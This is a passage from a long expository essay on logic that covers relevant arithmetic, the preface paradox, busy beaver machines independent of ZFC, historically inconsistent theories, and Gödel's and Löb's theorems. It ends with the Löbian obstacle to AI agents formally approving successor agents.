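This model doesn't rule out a proof of 0 = 2, because that equation is true modulo 2. Mortensen (2021), in *A Remark on Relevant Arithmetic*, recalls being puzzled for several days by Meyer's claim that R♯ proves no false equations, until he saw that one can change the modulus. Arithmetic modulo 3 rules out a proof of 0 = 2, and arithmetic modulo 17 rules out a proof of 3 + 6 = 4 × 4, which amounts to 9 = 16. A large enough modulus rules out a proof of any given false equation between particular numbers.

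R♯ might still prove some sentence together with its negation. The models cannot rule this out because they contain contradictions. Modulo 2, for example, both "1 + 1 = 0" and "1 + 1 ≠ 0" count as true. Meyer and Mortensen note that Gödel's second theorem prevents R♯ from proving that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

Meyer announced that he had repealed Gödel's theorem. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Meyer, 2021), a typescript he circulated privately in the 1970s, he argues that we want a consistency proof to give us confidence in ordinary sums. A contradiction elsewhere is a "flea bite" that we can isolate and ignore, and it becomes a "whale bite" only under explosion, the rule that a contradiction proves everything. He concedes that his correction of Gödel is philosophical and does not change the mathematics of the theorem. Weber (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic and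 Mathematical Pluralism*, suspects that many readers will find the word "repeal" misleading, since Gödel's theorem is about Peano arithmetic (PA) and Meyer's result is about another system, R♯. That objection seems right, but Meyer's guarantee is still worth having, because even if someone found a contradiction in R♯, it could not be used to prove that 0 = 1.

Meyer also hoped that R♯ would prove everything that PA proves. Harvey Friedman found that it doesn't, and he and Meyer published the result in *Whither relevant arithmetic?* (1992). Their example is a fact about square numbers: for every odd number m there is a number y such that, whatever z is, m and y − z² have no common factor greater than 1. If m is 3, for instance, y can be 2, because squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so 2 − z² is never a multiple of 3. As a formula, with m written as 2x + 1, the claim is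 that for every x there is a y such that for every z there are a and b with

a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1.

PA proves this statement, but R♯ does not. Any theorem of R♯ that can be stated this way, without negation, remains true when its variables stand for complex numbers, but this statement becomes false. If x is −½, then 2x + 1 is 0. Every complex number y has a square root, so we can choose z to make y − z² equal 0 too. The equation then becomes 0 = 1, whatever a and b are.

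It follows that R♯ sometimes proves both A and ¬A ∨ B without proving B. If it could always infer B from these, by a form of disjunctive syllogism, it would prove every theorem of PA. Ordinary number theory therefore depends on the inference that Meyer gave up to avoid explosion. A stronger system, R♯♯, does contain PA, but one of its rules has infinitely many premises, so no program could check its derivations. Friedman and Meyer left open whether a checkable system between R♯ and R♯♯ could contain PA.

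### The author who expects a mistake

Meyer changed the rules of logic to avoid explosion. In everyday reasoning, people avoid it because they don't draw all the consequences of what they believe, so their beliefs are not what logicians call "closed under deduction". The theorems of a formal system are closed under deduction by definition, since they include everything the rules allow one to derive.

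The preface paradox suggests that holding inconsistent beliefs isn't always laziness. An author has researched a book carefully and believes every claim in it. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some claim in this one is surely false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but each seems reasonable, and she doesn't know which one to give up.

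Suppose the book makes 500 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The author is therefore right to be confident that each claim is true and that the book contains a mistake. She would go wrong only if she combined the claims and concluded that all 500 are true.

The same reasoning applies to valid arguments in general. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. With three premises that are each 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 97% certain. With 500 such premises, the sum is 500%, which guarantees nothing. In explosion, the premises are A and ¬A. If A has a 90% chance of being true, then A has a 10% chance of being false and ¬A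 has a 90% chance of being false. These add up to 100%, as they would for any other probability of A. A contradiction therefore gives someone who reasons with probabilities no support for B, even though the argument from A and ¬A to B is classically valid.

Some philosophers would say that the author doesn't believe each claim but only considers it very likely, in which case her beliefs don't conflict. That may be the best description of her state of mind, but she still has to assert the claims one by one and act on them. AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, cannot describe her as believing all the claims and the preface too. It treats a person as believing whatever follows from her beliefs by classical logic, so an author with inconsistent beliefs would believe everything.

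### People and language models

A language model isn't closed under deduction either. It produces text that its training makes likely, and it does not assert every sentence even though its training data contain countless contradictions. It may tell one user that Mrs Lee's medicine is safe with alcohol and another that it is not, and still give sensible answers about everything else. So sensible answers on other subjects are poor evidence that a person or a model has no contradictory beliefs. Someone whose conflicting beliefs never come to mind together has no warning that anything is wrong, whereas the author of the book knows she has made a mistake somewhere.

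A reasoner that leaves most consequences of its claims undrawn will also miss some that matter, including those that would expose a contradiction. Its protection against proving everything disappears if someone writes the model's conflicting claims into a proof assistant as axioms, because the kernel will then accept a proof of anything.

Experiments on how language models answer from contradictory premises are hard to interpret. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models with public weights choose one of three labels for a statement. When the premises are inconsistent, the benchmark counts "Indeterminate" as correct, although in classical logic such premises imply every statement. The prompt doesn't tell the model to use this label for conflicting premises, so, as the paper acknowledges, a model's answer may depend on how it interprets the labels as well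 as on whether it noticed the contradiction.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Two of its inference patterns involve information that conflicts or may conflict. The stronger models all did well on one of them. On the other, Claude models scored above 80%, but versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 ranged from below chance to 100%. The results suggest that some models could reason sensibly from conflicting generalisations, but the experiment did not test whether a contradiction leads models to accept unrelated conclusions. To test that, one could give a model Mrs Lee's two entries, ask how many beds the hospital has, and ask separately whether the entries conflict. The second question is needed because a model that declines to guess the number of beds has avoided explosion but may still have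 overlooked the contradiction.

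## Contradictions that stay hidden

Anyone who reads both entries about Mrs Lee can notice that they contradict each other. But in a formal theory, a contradiction may follow from the axioms only after a long derivation. A simple program will find it eventually, but no general method can determine in advance how long that will take. Several published theories have turned out to be inconsistent, and in one case the contradiction went unnoticed for 43 years.

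### A search with no deadline

The search described earlier, which checks every finite text in order of length, can also look for a contradiction in a theory T. Yedidia and Aaronson describe a variant in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). It starts from the axioms and keeps applying every rule to every conclusion reached so far. Either search stops only if it finds a contradiction. If the first search has checked every text of up to a thousand symbols without stopping, we know only that any contradiction in T takes more than a thousand symbols to derive.

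We would know when to stop the search if we could calculate how long the shortest contradiction might be. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every inconsistent theory whose axioms take n symbols to write down has a derivation of ⊥ with at most f(n) symbols. We could then test whether a theory is consistent by checking every text up to that length.

No such function exists, because it would solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it ever halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. To see the connection, take any program p and add the axiom "p never halts" to Robinson arithmetic (Q).

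- If p halts, Q can prove that it does by working through the run, so the new theory is inconsistent.
- If p never halts, all the axioms of the new theory are true, so it is consistent.

The new theory is therefore inconsistent exactly when p halts. We could count the symbols in its axioms, calculate f(n), and check every text of up to f(n) symbols. If one of them was a derivation of ⊥, we would know that p halts, and otherwise that it runs forever. The same method would decide whether any given program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

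The argument rules out a method that works for all theories. Any single theory trivially has a bound, which is the length of its shortest contradiction, or 0 if it has none. But we may have no way to find that number.

### A contradiction too long to write out

Some Turing machines are short programs that run for a very long time. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table specifies, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. The machines discussed here use two symbols and start with a blank tape.

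The busy beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any halting k-state machine takes. BB(4) is 107, but BB(5) is 47,176,870. Yedidia and Aaronson give a lower bound for BB(6) of 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴, and researchers have since found six-state machines that run far longer before halting.

Let p be a six-state machine that halts after more than 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. Its table has only twelve entries. If we add the axiom "p never halts" to Peano arithmetic (PA), the resulting theory is inconsistent. But a derivation of the contradiction that followed the run step by step would have far more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

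This contradiction also has a shorter derivation. Researchers found patterns in p's run and used them to show that it halts, without running every step, and PA can do the same by induction. But there cannot always be a shortcut. The argument about Q also works for PA, because PA's axioms are true too. So for any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a halting program of some length n for which the shortest contradiction in PA plus "this program never halts" has more than f(n) symbols.

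Someone who uses a theory of this kind without knowing that p halts will never reach a wrong answer to a calculation by a derivation short enough to write out. A short derivation of 12 × 12 = 145, combined with the short derivation of 12 × 12 ≠ 145, would give a short contradiction, and the theory has none. Yet the theory proves the false statement "p never halts" in a single line, because it is an axiom. A false claim about every step of a run can therefore be easy to prove even if the contradiction it causes is too long to write out.

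### Turing machines that test set theory

ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the usual foundation of modern mathematics. A Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. If ZFC is also Σ1-sound, it cannot prove that the machine halts either. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this, since a consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency, as the theory U described earlier does.

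Since 2015, researchers have competed to build the smallest machine whose running forever ZFC cannot prove. Adam Yedidia's thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), described one with 340,943 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records, including these:

| Date | States | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
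| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 7,910-state machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, who found that if the statement is true, ZFC is consistent. The machine's builders therefore didn't have to program the axioms of ZFC or the rules of logic into it. But the statement is tied to a theory stronger than ZFC, so the machine might halt even if ZFC is consistent. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, notes that the 2016 result had to assume the consistency of a stronger system. According to BusyBeaverWiki,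 Friedman has not published a proof of the theorem that the 2016 result relies on.

O'Rear's machines and their successors search directly for a contradiction. They save states by leaving out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which among other things stops a set from being a member of itself. Ligocki and House explain in comments on Wade's machine that leaving out these axioms doesn't affect whether a contradiction exists. Within the weaker theory, one can define the sets built up in stages from the empty set and prove that the axioms of ZF, including regularity, hold for them. Any derivation of a contradiction in ZF therefore translates into one in the weaker theory. Gödel's "constructible" sets provide a similar translation from ZFC to ZF.

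Ligocki also warned that small programming errors could affect all the machines up to Wade's, because nobody had formally verified them. An error could make a machine halt, or run forever, for reasons unrelated to set theory. The 254-, 230- and 215-state machines each come with a verification in the proof assistant Rocq, and language models helped write all three.

A table of 430 entries is thus enough to express the question of whether ZFC is consistent. If the 215-state machine has not halted after BB(215) steps, it never will, so running it for that many steps would in principle settle the question. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). Otherwise it could prove its own consistency by working through that many steps of the machine's run. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is at least 6, since ZF could reproduce the existing proof for BB(5).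 BusyBeaverWiki reports Aaronson's conjecture that 20 states are enough.

### Five inconsistent theories

Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC. Other theories by leading logicians have fared worse.

| Theory | Written or published | Contradiction reported | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* | 1893 | 1902 | Bertrand Russell |
| Church's logic | 1932 | 1935 | Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser |
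| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | 1942 | J. B. Rosser |
| Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | 1972 | Jean-Yves Girard |
| Gödel's ontological argument | 1970 | 2013 | Leo-II, an automated prover |

Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic, and he wrote out his proofs in such detail that readers could check every step, but one of his axioms, Basic Law V, led to a contradiction. The axiom gives every concept an "extension", roughly the class of things that fall under the concept, and implies that two concepts have the same extension only if the same things fall under both. The contradiction comes from the concept R, "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under", whose extension we can call r. If r does not fall under R, then r is the extension of a concept it does not fall under, so it does fall under R. If r does fall under R, then it is the extension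 of some concept F that it does not fall under. But F and R have the same extension, so the same things fall under both, and r does not fall under R.

Russell sent Frege the paradox in a letter while the second volume was at the printer's. Frege added an appendix with a weaker version of Basic Law V, but this version also leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects. Philosophers later noticed that Frege's arithmetic hardly needs Basic Law V. He used it to derive what we now call Hume's principle, that two concepts have the same number exactly when their instances can be paired off one to one, and most of his work on arithmetic follows from that principle. Hume's principle is consistent if standard second-order arithmetic is.

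Alonzo Church's logic allowed functions to take any expression as input, including themselves. Church hoped to avoid Russell's paradox by restricting the law of excluded middle. But his students Kleene and Rosser derived a contradiction, and Haskell Curry later found a much shorter derivation for similar systems. For any statement B, such systems contain a statement C that is equivalent to "if C, then B". If we assume C, then "if C, then B" is also true, so B follows. This proves "if C, then B", which is equivalent to C, so C is true, and so is B. Kleene had to rework results he had proved in Church's logic. The part of the system that deals only with functions, the lambda calculus, turned out to be consistent, and Church used it in 1936 to show that no program can decide which sentences are derivable.

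Willard Van Orman Quine's book distinguished classes that can be members of other classes from those that cannot, and one of its axioms allowed too many classes to be members. Hao Wang found a repair, which Quine adopted in 1951. Wang also showed that the repaired system is consistent if an older theory of Quine's, New Foundations, is consistent. The consistency of New Foundations took much longer to settle. In 2024, Sky Wilshaw finished checking Randall Holmes's proof of it with the proof assistant Lean.

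A theory by Per Martin-Löf had a type of all types, which was therefore a member of itself. He had a proof that every calculation in the theory ends, which would have shown that the theory was consistent. But the proof relied on the same kind of assumption as the theory, so it could not rule out a contradiction. After Girard found one, Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a sequence of "universes", each a member of the next. Rocq and Lean use such sequences today.

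In these four cases, people found the contradictions by adapting paradoxes or arguments they already knew. Russell had been studying Cantor's proof that there is no largest infinite number, and Kleene and Rosser used Richard's paradox about numbers that can be defined in words. Rosser and Girard both used Burali-Forti's paradox, in which the collection of all ordinal numbers would need an ordinal larger than any in it. A contradiction that resembles no known paradox might stay hidden longer. We know only about contradictions that someone has found, so we cannot infer from these cases how many others remain.

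### Gödel's missing condition

Gödel's ontological argument is a proof in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, that a godlike being exists. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, recount that Gödel showed Dana Scott a sketch of it in the spring of 1970 and asked him to keep it confidential. Scott mentioned the proof in a seminar soon afterwards, and his slightly modified version became widely known. Gödel's own manuscript was later found among his papers.

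In Gödel's manuscript, a property is an "essence" of x if anything that had it would necessarily have all of x's properties. Gödel left out the condition that x itself must have the property, and this omission leads to a contradiction.

1. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself. It is therefore vacuously true that anything with this property would have all of x's properties, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything.
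2. Gödel defines "x necessarily exists" to mean that each of x's essences must have an instance.
3. His axioms imply that something could exist necessarily. If it did, something would have to be different from itself, which is impossible.

Scott's version avoids the contradiction because it adds the missing condition. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) describes this as a change he made while transcribing the argument. Neither he nor anyone else seems to have realised that the argument's consistency depended on it.

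In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report that the prover Leo-II detected the inconsistency automatically in 2013, but that they took a long time to understand and verify its refutation. To finish that work, which they reported in 2016, they had to reconstruct the refutation in the proof assistant Isabelle. The error was probably less well hidden than the 43 years before its detection suggest, since many commentators were working from Scott's version. When Timothy Chow called it a "minor, fixable bug" on a logicians' mailing list, Benzmueller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, replied that he knew of no earlier report of it.

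Scott's axioms are consistent and imply that a godlike being necessarily exists. They also imply "modal collapse", which means that everything true is necessarily true. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) found that both results require the same weak assumption about possible worlds: if one world is possible relative to another, the reverse also holds. Someone who rejects modal collapse therefore cannot keep the proof by switching to a modal logic with only that assumption. They must reject one of Scott's axioms or definitions.

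### Wittgenstein and Turing on falling bridges

Alan Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, where the two disagreed about whether an unnoticed contradiction does any harm. In the abridged transcript in *Wittgenstein Vs Turing* (2013), Turing accepts that the real harm comes only with an application, "in which a bridge may fall down".

Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, identifies two objections that Turing made to Wittgenstein's relaxed attitude to contradictions. The first is that refusing to draw conclusions from a contradiction isn't enough, because one can still derive any statement by another route. Curry's argument, published three years later, for example, reaches B without passing through a contradiction. The second concerns clerks who use a logical system to design a bridge. The bridge falls down,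 and someone finds a contradiction in the system only afterwards. The philosopher Charles Chihara, who sides with Turing, adds that the engineers could recheck their data and retest their physical theories and find nothing wrong. In ordinary logic, they could also check every step of the calculation and find that each one followed the rules.

Wittgenstein replied that a bridge falls because the engineers used a wrong law of nature or made a mistake in calculation. Suppose they derive both F = ma, Newton's law relating force, mass and acceleration, and F ≠ ma. On Matthíasson's reading, the false statement F ≠ ma endangers the bridge, and it would be just as dangerous if it came from a consistent theory. A contradiction always includes something false, so it need not be counted as a separate cause of failure. Finding a contradiction also doesn't undo the successful work people have already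 done, and they would go on counting and weighing as before. Wittgenstein did not want to keep explosion, and he told his students that a calculus in which anything follows would be useless.

Matthíasson also answers Chihara that if the engineers have a rule against drawing conclusions from contradictions, then doing so is an ordinary miscalculation, which they can find by rechecking their work. But this assumes that they adopted a suitable paraconsistent logic before they started. Turing's clerks had not, and resolving to avoid contradictions is little help to people who don't know they have derived one. More recently, *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) argues that Wittgenstein was questioning what Turing's claim meant, not denying that such disasters would happen.

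In arithmetic, falsehood and contradiction are more closely connected than Wittgenstein's reply suggests. As explained earlier, a theory that contains Q and proves a false Π1 statement, such as a wrong product, is inconsistent. So if clerks follow such a theory's rules correctly and multiply wrongly, its axioms must contradict each other. Turing was right that a guarantee of consistency would exclude this kind of error. Wittgenstein's point is stronger for physics, where a wrong coefficient can do great damage without contradicting anything.

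Turing said in the lectures that Russell's paradox could produce a wrong multiplication in Frege's symbolism. He was right, but someone multiplying in the normal way would not encounter the paradox, because the normal steps don't involve concepts like R. None of the five contradictions is known to have caused a wrong sum or a fallen bridge. That isn't strong evidence against Turing, since nobody used these theories to build anything.

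The cases are a better test of Wittgenstein's claim that a contradiction does not spoil earlier work. Most of Frege's arithmetic survived, as did the lambda calculus, although it took decades to see how little of Basic Law V Frege had needed. Gödel's manuscript is a clearer problem for Wittgenstein. It was meant to prove a conclusion, but its axioms also implied the opposite, so the proof had no value even before Leo-II exposed the contradiction. Martin-Löf's proof that all calculations end was likewise worthless from the start.

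Wittgenstein's attitude is easier to defend when people use a theory for something other than proof. Since 2016 the main compiler for the programming language Haskell has treated the type of all types as a member of itself, as Martin-Löf's first theory did. Haskell's types were already inconsistent as a logic, because a program that runs forever can have any type. But programmers use them mainly to catch mistakes such as passing text to a function that takes a number, and the contradiction doesn't interfere with that.

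## Why a system cannot prove its own consistency

Martin-Löf tried to prove that every calculation in his theory ends, but his proof failed because it relied on the same kind of assumption as the theory. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers a stricter case, in which a proof of a theory's consistency may use only that theory's own axioms and rules. Gödel stated the theorem in 1931 and outlined a proof. In a 1939 textbook, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out the conditions the proof needs, and Martin Löb later simplified them.

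### The theorem and its conditions

As before, □P is the arithmetical sentence that P is derivable in T, and Con(T) is ¬□⊥. The theorem is that T does not prove Con(T) if all of the following hold:

- A program can list T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to prove the results of computations.
- The formula □ meets the three Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, given below.
- T is consistent.

The requirement that a program can list T's axioms ensures that arithmetic can describe T's derivations. If we took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting theory would be consistent and would settle every arithmetical question, but no program could list its axioms. No formula of arithmetic would pick out its theorems either, so there would be no sentence Con(T) for it to prove.

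T needs arithmetic partly so that we can construct sentences in it that refer to themselves. For any formula F(x), the diagonal lemma gives a sentence S, with code number s, such that T proves S ↔ F(s). To find S, we use a computable operation d on code numbers. If n is the code of a formula with a variable x, then d(n) is the code of the sentence we get by replacing x with n. Let B(x) be the formula "F holds of d(x)", let b be its code, and let S be B(b). Then S means that F holds of d(b). Since S is the sentence we get by putting b into B, its code s is d(b). T can prove that d(b) = s by calculating d(b), so it proves that S is equivalent to F(s).

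The Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions must hold for all sentences A and B:

- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A.

P1 holds because a derivation of A is a finite text with a code number n, and T can confirm by calculation that n codes a derivation of A. For P2, we join the derivations of A → B and A and add B by modus ponens. T has to prove that this always works. P3 is the argument for P1 carried out inside T, and it is much harder to establish. *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the details for PA at about a dozen pages. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is too weak for this proof of the theorem, but PA and ZFC meet all three conditions.

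A small change to the formula shows why the conditions matter. Let □*P mean "P is derivable in PA, and P is not the sentence ⊥". If PA is consistent, □* picks out exactly the theorems of PA. PA also proves ¬□*⊥, because the definition of □* excludes ⊥. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, since □* does not meet P2. To prove P2 for □*, PA would have to prove that A and A → ⊥ are never both derivable, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

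A formula can also meet the conditions without describing provability. The textbook's example is "x codes a sentence", which meets all three. For that formula, Gödel's theorem shows only that a consistent T cannot prove that ⊥ is not a sentence, as expected, since ⊥ is one.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent in T to □H, so that H amounts to "this sentence is provable". Does T prove it? Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which no consistent T can prove, but for H either answer seemed possible. Löb found in 1955 that T does prove H, and his argument establishes something more general:

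If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof resembles Curry's argument about a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C, then B". Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so Löb used provability and constructed a sentence S that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". T proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → P) (diagonal lemma)
2. S → (□S → P) (from 1)
3. □(S → (□S → P)) (from 2 by P1)
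4. □S → □(□S → P) (from 3 by P2)
5. □S → (□□S → □P) (from 4 by P2)
6. □S → □□S (P3)
7. □S → □P (from 5 and 6)
8. □P → P (assumption)
9. □S → P (from 7 and 8)
10. S (from 1 and 9)
11. □S (from 10 by P1)
12. P (from 9 and 11)

The proof up to line 7 shows that a derivation of S would yield a derivation of P. Given a derivation of S, we could derive □S → P using line 2 and □S by P1, and P would follow. P1, P2 and P3 let us carry out this reasoning in T. Only line 8 uses the assumption. Without it, we can prove in T that S is provable only if P is, but not that P is true.

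For Henkin's sentence the assumption comes free. H is equivalent to □H, so T proves □H → H, and therefore H.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) mentions work on agents that use Löb's theorem to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a derivation in PA that the other will cooperate. Both will cooperate, although it may look as if they will search forever. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If PA proves P, each program will eventually find its derivation, so both will cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both searches succeed.

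### From Löb's theorem to Gödel's

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, the assumption in line 8. If T proves Con(T), it therefore proves this assumption, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T). With this choice of P, the sentence S amounts to "this sentence is not provable", the sentence Gödel used.

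A system T that meets the conditions and proves Con(T) is therefore inconsistent. We can turn its derivation of Con(T) into a derivation of ⊥ by writing out the twelve lines in full, with the derivations that P1 to P3 require. By contrast, if PA is consistent, the theory U (PA plus ¬Con(PA)) is also consistent, even though it proves its own inconsistency.

Even without Gödel's theorem, a proof of Con(T) in T would have been worthless as evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T would prove every sentence, by explosion, including Con(T). The theorem's more serious consequence was the loss of the finitary proof that Hilbert wanted, since a weaker theory contained in T cannot prove Con(T) if T cannot.

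### Trusting one theorem at a time

Con(T) excludes contradictions, but a user of T also wants to know that its theorems are true. No single sentence of arithmetic can express this, because arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences. We can instead express it for one sentence P at a time, as □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true". Logicians call these statements reflection principles.

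By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection principle □P → P only when it already proves P. The principle is then trivial, since an implication follows from its conclusion. PA proves the principle for 2 + 2 = 4 because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the principle for 2 + 2 = 5. If it did, it could use its refutation of 2 + 2 = 5 to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is not provable, and hence that PA is consistent.

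Goldbach's conjecture is a less obvious case. PA can reproduce the earlier argument about Π1 statements and prove "if PA is consistent, then if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true". But PA can prove this statement without the consistency condition only if it proves Goldbach's conjecture itself.

We can add all the reflection principles for T to its axioms. If T is sound, so is the new theory, but the added principles cover only derivations in T, and the new theory has others. We could try to use the diagonal lemma to write axioms that cover every derivation in the new theory, including those that use these axioms themselves. The theory would then prove □P → P for every P, where □ now means provability in the new theory. By Löb's theorem, it would prove every P, so it would be inconsistent.

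Following the logician Raymond Smullyan, Ahrenbach applies the same argument to beliefs. If □P means "the agent believes P", the conditions are that the agent believes every theorem of its logic, believes what follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, and believes that it holds each of its beliefs. If the agent can also form sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P", Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs, so it can believe "if I believe P, then P is true" only if it believes P.

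This is a problem for the standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, which have "if the agent knows P, then P is true" as an axiom. If self-referential sentences are allowed, these logics imply that the agent knows everything, true or false. The usual logic of belief, KD45, assumes that beliefs are consistent rather than true, but this still leads to a contradiction. Ahrenbach concludes that these logics cannot describe people or similar agents, and he proposes two weaker ones that avoid the problem.

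The logics are consistent as usually stated because they contain no self-referential sentences. People can understand such sentences, as Ahrenbach says, but they do not meet Löb's conditions, because they do not believe every theorem of logic or draw every consequence of their beliefs. Ahrenbach's result is therefore a difficulty for idealised reasoners, and a person can think "what I believe about this is true" without coming to believe everything.

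### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem matters more to a machine that must prove its conclusions before acting on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the resulting difficulty the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). The paper studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. It calls them "tiling" agents because the same design repeats from one generation to the next.

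Suppose that an agent takes an action only after deriving in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but which is faster and may think of actions that the agent has not. Before building it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It might reason as follows, where b is any action:

1. If the successor takes action b, it has derived "b is safe" in T.
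2. So if the successor takes action b, "b is safe" is provable in T.
3. So if the successor takes action b, b is safe.

The agent can establish line 2 from the successor's design. To reach line 3, it needs the reflection principle "if 'b is safe' is provable in T, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe. The proof stops here, even though the successor has no fault and uses the same logic as the agent.

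The agent could try to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, but it would then have to do the successor's thinking itself. A more capable successor is useful because it will find things its builder cannot foresee. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection".

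Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a simpler case with the same difficulty. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to obtain the derivation and check every line, although it has already established that the check will succeed. The same problem may arise without an assistant, since a short argument can show that A has a derivation too long for anyone to write out.

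### A weaker logic for each generation

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus axioms to the effect that whatever PA proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent using T₃ can complete the safety argument for a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ contains the reflection principles for T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses PA. The agent using PA cannot approve a successor that also uses PA. It could approve successors that use weaker systems of arithmetic, but those would run out too.

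Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain. Even if the first agent had all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and could therefore approve a successor at any of these levels, it would have to choose one. If it chose T₁₀₀₀, there could be a thousand more handovers before the chain reached PA. Each generation would also have a weaker logic than the last, although the successors are meant to be more capable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered them only a partial solution.

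The LessWrong discussion *escaping the loebian obstacle* includes a proposal to let agents hold beliefs about their logic, including the belief that it is sound, so that they could accept a derivation from any source. A reply points out that adding this belief to the logic creates a new system, which includes the soundness of the old system but not its own. The agent can trust others that use the old logic, but the obstacle returns when it considers a successor that shares its beliefs about logic.

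### Changing the rule for action

The agent might not need to prove that its successor's theorems are true if a weaker result is enough for it to act. Weaver considers a rule that lets a machine act once it proves either A or □A. This rule covers the case of the assistant, since the assistant's report lets the machine prove □A. It also covers derivations too long to write out.

But the rule fails for some statements about all numbers. A machine may be able to prove that every instance of a statement is provable without being able to prove the statement. Let A(g) be "the number g does not code a derivation of ⊥ in T". T can prove that A(g) is provable for every g, by considering two cases:

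- If g does not code such a derivation, T can confirm this by calculation.
- If g does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).

If T could then conclude that A(g) is true for every g, it would have proved Con(T). So no consistent T that contains PA can always infer "every instance is true" from "every instance is provable". The rule also does not allow the machine to act when it has proved only "A is true or A is provable", although either possibility would seem to justify the action.

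Deleting the provability symbols, so that □A is treated as A wherever it occurs, can turn a theorem into a false statement. Weaver gives the example of Gödel's second theorem for PA, "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent", which PA itself proves. Here "PA is inconsistent" means that PA proves 0 = 1, so deleting both references to provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

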